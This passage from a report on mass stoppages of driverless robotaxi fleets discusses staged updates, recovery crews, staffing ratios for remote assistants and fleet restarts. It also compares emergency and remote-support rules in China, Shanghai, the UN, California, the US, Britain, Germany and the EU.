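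If all 800 cars then head for the depot together, they create a traffic jam and cross more dark junctions. With staged parking, the nearest cars go to the depot and the others go to car parks or quiet kerbs that the operator has arranged beforehand.

### Updates that reach every car

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later, after it had crashed about 8.5 million of them. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A staged update would have reached a small group first, and the company later adopted staged releases for this kind of update. The incident also shows that rollback, which restores the previous version, works only if the affected machine can still receive and install that version.

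When a robotaxi operator rolls out an update in stages, each stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose an operator with 3,000 cars updates 30 of them, and each drives 300 km a day.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 30 cars meet it in a day | Chance that they meet it in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 km | 59% | 99.8% |
| Once in 1 million km | 0.9% | 6% |
| Only in a blackout | Almost none | Almost none |

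The full fleet would encounter the fault in the second row about six times a week on average. Waymo's school-bus fault was probably of this kind. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, and if only 1% of the cars had received the update, they would have caused about 0.2 of those. Staged updates therefore protect well against an error that stops cars immediately but poorly against a rare misjudgement. They also delay safety fixes, so the operator has to weigh the danger of a hasty correction against that of leaving the old fault in most of the fleet for another week.

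### Crews and telephone lines

Some cars will need a person to fetch them, as at least 63 did in the San Francisco blackout. If each retrieval takes 40 minutes and the 63 calls are spread evenly over eight hours, five or six crews can handle them. If all 63 cars fail within 15 minutes and the operator wants to send someone to each one immediately, it needs 63 crews. Traffic will also slow the crews down, so an operator can't rely on its average response time when many cars fail at once.

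Emergency services need a line that doesn't depend on how busy the remote assistants or customer service agents are. A separate number is not enough: San Francisco's dispatchers had a dedicated number for Waymo, and their 31 calls still took an average of 5 minutes each. A dispatcher can tell every car to avoid an area faster with a single electronic message than with a phone call, but the message can't move a car that is boxed in or has an empty battery. To move such a car, a firefighter needs to be able to speak to someone through it or drive it away.

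### Restarting and rehearsing

Restarting a whole fleet at once can overload the staff a second time. Suppose 800 parked cars each need one confirmation before they set off, and the assistants can spare time for 90 confirmations a minute. If all the cars send their requests together, the last one waits almost 9 minutes. If the operator releases 80 cars a minute, the whole fleet is moving after 10 minutes, about a minute later, but no queue forms and no car waits in the road.

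Facebook restarted this way in October 2021, after a maintenance error disconnected its data centres for about six hours. It brought its services back gradually because a sudden jump in electricity use could have caused further failures. The company said that its regular drills, in which it took a data centre offline, had helped its engineers manage the return. But it had never rehearsed losing the whole network that connected the centres.

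Large American airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years. A robotaxi operator could run a smaller drill by cutting the data link to 100 cars on closed roads at night, or by sending its assistants a simulated surge of requests. The second drill needs no cars and would directly test the part that failed in San Francisco.

### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard written for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. Models like those that stopped in Wuhan may therefore have until mid-2028 to comply.

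The standard sets an order of preference for where a car stops in a minimal risk manoeuvre. A Level 3 car whose driver doesn't take over must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. The car must turn on its hazard lights, and the driver can't use the system again until the car has been switched off and restarted. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told Xinhua in August 2026 that a Level 4 car must aim for a safe area clear of traffic and can't rely on a driver in the car as a backup. Depending on how severe the failure is, it may instead stop at the roadside or in its lane.

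Whether this would prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan depends on what counts as severe. A car with no data link can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake, so there is little reason to let it stop in a fast lane. A draft of the standard required the car to control itself safely if its connection or remote assistance failed. The final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. EVMagz reported that the draft allowed Level 4 cars to use remote assistance, and required them to yield to emergency services and be able to communicate with the police.

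The approval process has three parts, according to an industry ministry statement carried by CCTV News in August 2026. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and its safety file, and an outside laboratory then runs confirmation tests on a track, on roads and in simulation. Beijing's 2025 draft standard for track tests lists a separate group of tests for communication between the vehicle and the cloud. Such tests can show what one car does when its link fails, but not whether 100 cars would all find places to stop or how long their passengers would wait for an answer.

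Manufacturers played a large part in the drafting. Global Times lists 18 vehicle makers and a Baidu company among the drafting organisations. Their knowledge is useful, but they also stood to benefit from requirements their vehicles could already meet.

### Shanghai's 15 minutes

Chinese cities regulate operations in more detail. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, summarises Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026. If a driverless vehicle becomes stuck, it must respond in a way that minimises risk, and the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The company must also have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, or one for every three if the authorities approve. After certain serious crashes or events, the company must suspend operation immediately and report.

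These ratios are far stricter than Waymo's practice of about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. At one officer for every three vehicles, the 800 cars in the earlier example would have about 267 officers. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could clear over 530 requests a minute, more than double the 250 produced even in the 4-minute case. A Shanghai fleet would therefore be unlikely to suffer a backlog like San Francisco's. But a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, which would remove much of the saving from having no drivers. The rule is also much less effective against a network failure than against a shortage of available staff.

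Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, also requires at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. Chongqing's legislation, in force since 1 November, lets remote officers take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. Remote takeover makes the connection more important to safety and gives attackers more to gain from compromising it.

### The freeze after Wuhan

China's freeze on new Level 4 permits after the Wuhan outage limited how many more cars could fail together while officials investigated. It didn't make the existing cars any safer, and it penalised companies whose cars hadn't stopped.

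Apollo Go had partly resumed service in Wuhan by early August. On 10 September, nine central government agencies issued an industry plan whose goals include the large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030, with a safety record substantially better than human drivers', according to the Chinese standards guide. Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the fault, so neither the resumed service nor the plan shows that it has been fixed.

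Parliament is considering a draft traffic law that would give authorities a more selective tool. Article 101 of the draft, published for comment on 28 August 2026, would let them order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that presents a road-safety risk. Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic offences committed while the system was driving. If the draft becomes law, a company whose cars blocked lanes could face these consequences directly.

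### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two closely related texts on automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and is not yet in force. According to a UN notice, it will become a regulation unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

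The regulations rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. UN News (2026) adds that independent auditors check the safety management system throughout the product's life, and that simulations must meet credibility standards. This approach suits driving automation because no fixed list of tests could cover every road, but it works only if the manufacturer's safety case covers the right dangers.

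Under the accompanying guidance, an assessor may run confirmation tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, including in simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor could therefore ask for a simulated blackout. But assessors are also meant to consider the scenarios in the safety case when choosing tests, so a manufacturer that left out mass stoppages might never be tested on them.

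The draft regulation also limits how much a vehicle may disrupt traffic. Britain proposed guidance clarifying that this doesn't forbid ordinary interaction, such as joining a motorway, slowing for a light or waiting to turn. The guidance is sensible for a single car but less helpful for a fleet. A car that waits 5 minutes at a junction might seem only mildly disruptive in a test, but 440 cars doing the same can block a district.

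The guidance covers police and other officials in more detail. A system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to their instructions, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. The manufacturer may rely partly on remote staff, or let the official drive the vehicle. Both are reasonable backups, but remote staff may be unreachable in the kind of emergency that brings officials onto the street.

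Remote support is the clearest omission. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal based on a count of 19 references to remote activities in the draft, of which only "remote termination" was defined. Experts later proposed guidance explaining that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean help with a manoeuvre while the system keeps driving. The same proposal describes this as a developing area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the first version doesn't address. It wants to present intermediate amendments by January 2028 and the final round by January 2029.

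Narrower documents fill part of the gap. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) sets requirements and test procedures for remote support, but only for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), from the French transport ministry, states the more general principle that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the operator must include that intervention in its demonstration of safety. A company following this principle would have to treat slow answers as a safety problem if its cars waited for them in live traffic.

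### California and Washington

California has the most specific rules on emergencies. State law AB 1777, whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, requires operators of driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that lets an official beside it speak to a remote human. Officials can send an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area on a map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

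The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in 2026 to go with the law. The rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They also let the department impose limited penalties, such as reducing a company's fleet or the areas where it may operate, without suspending its whole permit. A smaller fleet reduces the number of cars that can request help at the same time, so this power could be useful after a blackout like San Francisco's.

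The 30-second rule would have made the 53-minute call during that blackout a clear breach. The geofencing rule might also have kept cars away from the Grant Avenue fire. But both deadlines are for communication, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that a stuck car gets moved, because a company could answer in 10 seconds and still have no crew nearby.

California also assumes that messages get through. Its rules require a driverless car to meet the definition of Level 4 or 5, so the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The rules therefore allow the car to stop in its lane when the connection fails, as long as the company can defend that as the least risky option.

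The federal government has mostly used guidance. NHTSA's July 2026 letter on emergency scenes makes it harder for a company to excuse repeated failures there as rare cases, but it doesn't create a staffing ratio or a deadline. The agency can still seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. On 31 July it began collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, with a possible chapter on emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs for a year and may be extended.

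Before the vote, NHTSA also asked for public comment on the UN text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). UN approval doesn't by itself change American law, so NHTSA would have to make its own rule. Congress has been considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers to prepare a safety case. Federal officials could then examine the safety case, but its value for fleets would depend on whether it had to cover shared failures.

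### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for a vehicle with no driver. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore can't meet that test by having remote staff constantly ready to take control. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and has created a separate permit for earlier passenger services. Regulations will set out much of what an operator must do, so the Act gives no staffing ratio or response time.

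Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic without delay.

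This is the clearest rule on what a car must do without a link. It could also cause trouble in a large network failure, because the law requires every affected vehicle to stop. A hundred cars stopping in good places would be much better than what happened in Wuhan, but a short loss of signal would still end a hundred trips. Germany also began a five-year trial of remote driving on public roads in December 2025, under a separate ordinance.

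According to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's approval scheme for fully automated vehicles has allowed up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year across the Union, but technology and regulation have since made large-scale deployment possible. The limit reduces how many cars of one type can fail together, so if it is lifted, another safeguard will be needed.

### Four questions for the rules

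| Where | Must the vehicle cope without a link? | Is remote staffing regulated? | Is a response time set? | Is a fleet-wide failure tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, national | Yes, in the draft standard | Standard covers remote assistance; cities set ratios | None reported | No |
| Shanghai | Must minimise risk if stuck | One officer per vehicle, or per three with approval | Staff sent within 15 minutes | No |
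| United Nations | Only under general fallback duties | Left to later amendments | No | No |
| California | Indirectly, by requiring Level 4 or 5 | Training, but no fixed ratio | 30 seconds for calls, 2 minutes for geofencing | No |
| US federal | No specific rule | No | No | No |
| Britain | Not spelled out in the Act | Licensed operator | No figure in the Act | No |
| Germany | Yes, by stopping in a safe place | Qualified technical supervisor | "Without delay", but no figure | No |

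The last column shows the published requirements, but a regulator may ask an individual company for more. The gap in these requirements is the most serious one because both large stoppages involved many cars that might each have passed an inspection. Regulators assess a type of car for vehicle approval and a company for an operating permit, but a backlog depends on the cars, the staff and the city together.

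The second gap is that the staffing rules set a ratio of officers to vehicles, which is easy to inspect but doesn't account for how often the cars request help. A staff of 70 that is plenty when cars request help every 16 minutes can be far too small when they request it every 4 minutes. A limit on how long a car may wait in a traffic lane would address the harm directly, and companies could meet it with better software, more staff or fewer cars.

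Reporting requirements are also weak. Some UN reporting thresholds depend on crash-recorder triggers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a car that comes to a gentle stop in a lane wouldn't activate one. Other reporting categories may cover some of these stops. But a regulator that receives reports one vehicle at a time could still miss that 100 cars stopped within the same ten minutes.

A regulator could run a basic, inexpensive test of the remote staff by estimating the backlog of requests from the number of assistants on duty, the time each answer takes, and how often each car requests help when traffic signals are out. Waymo has disclosed only the first of these figures.
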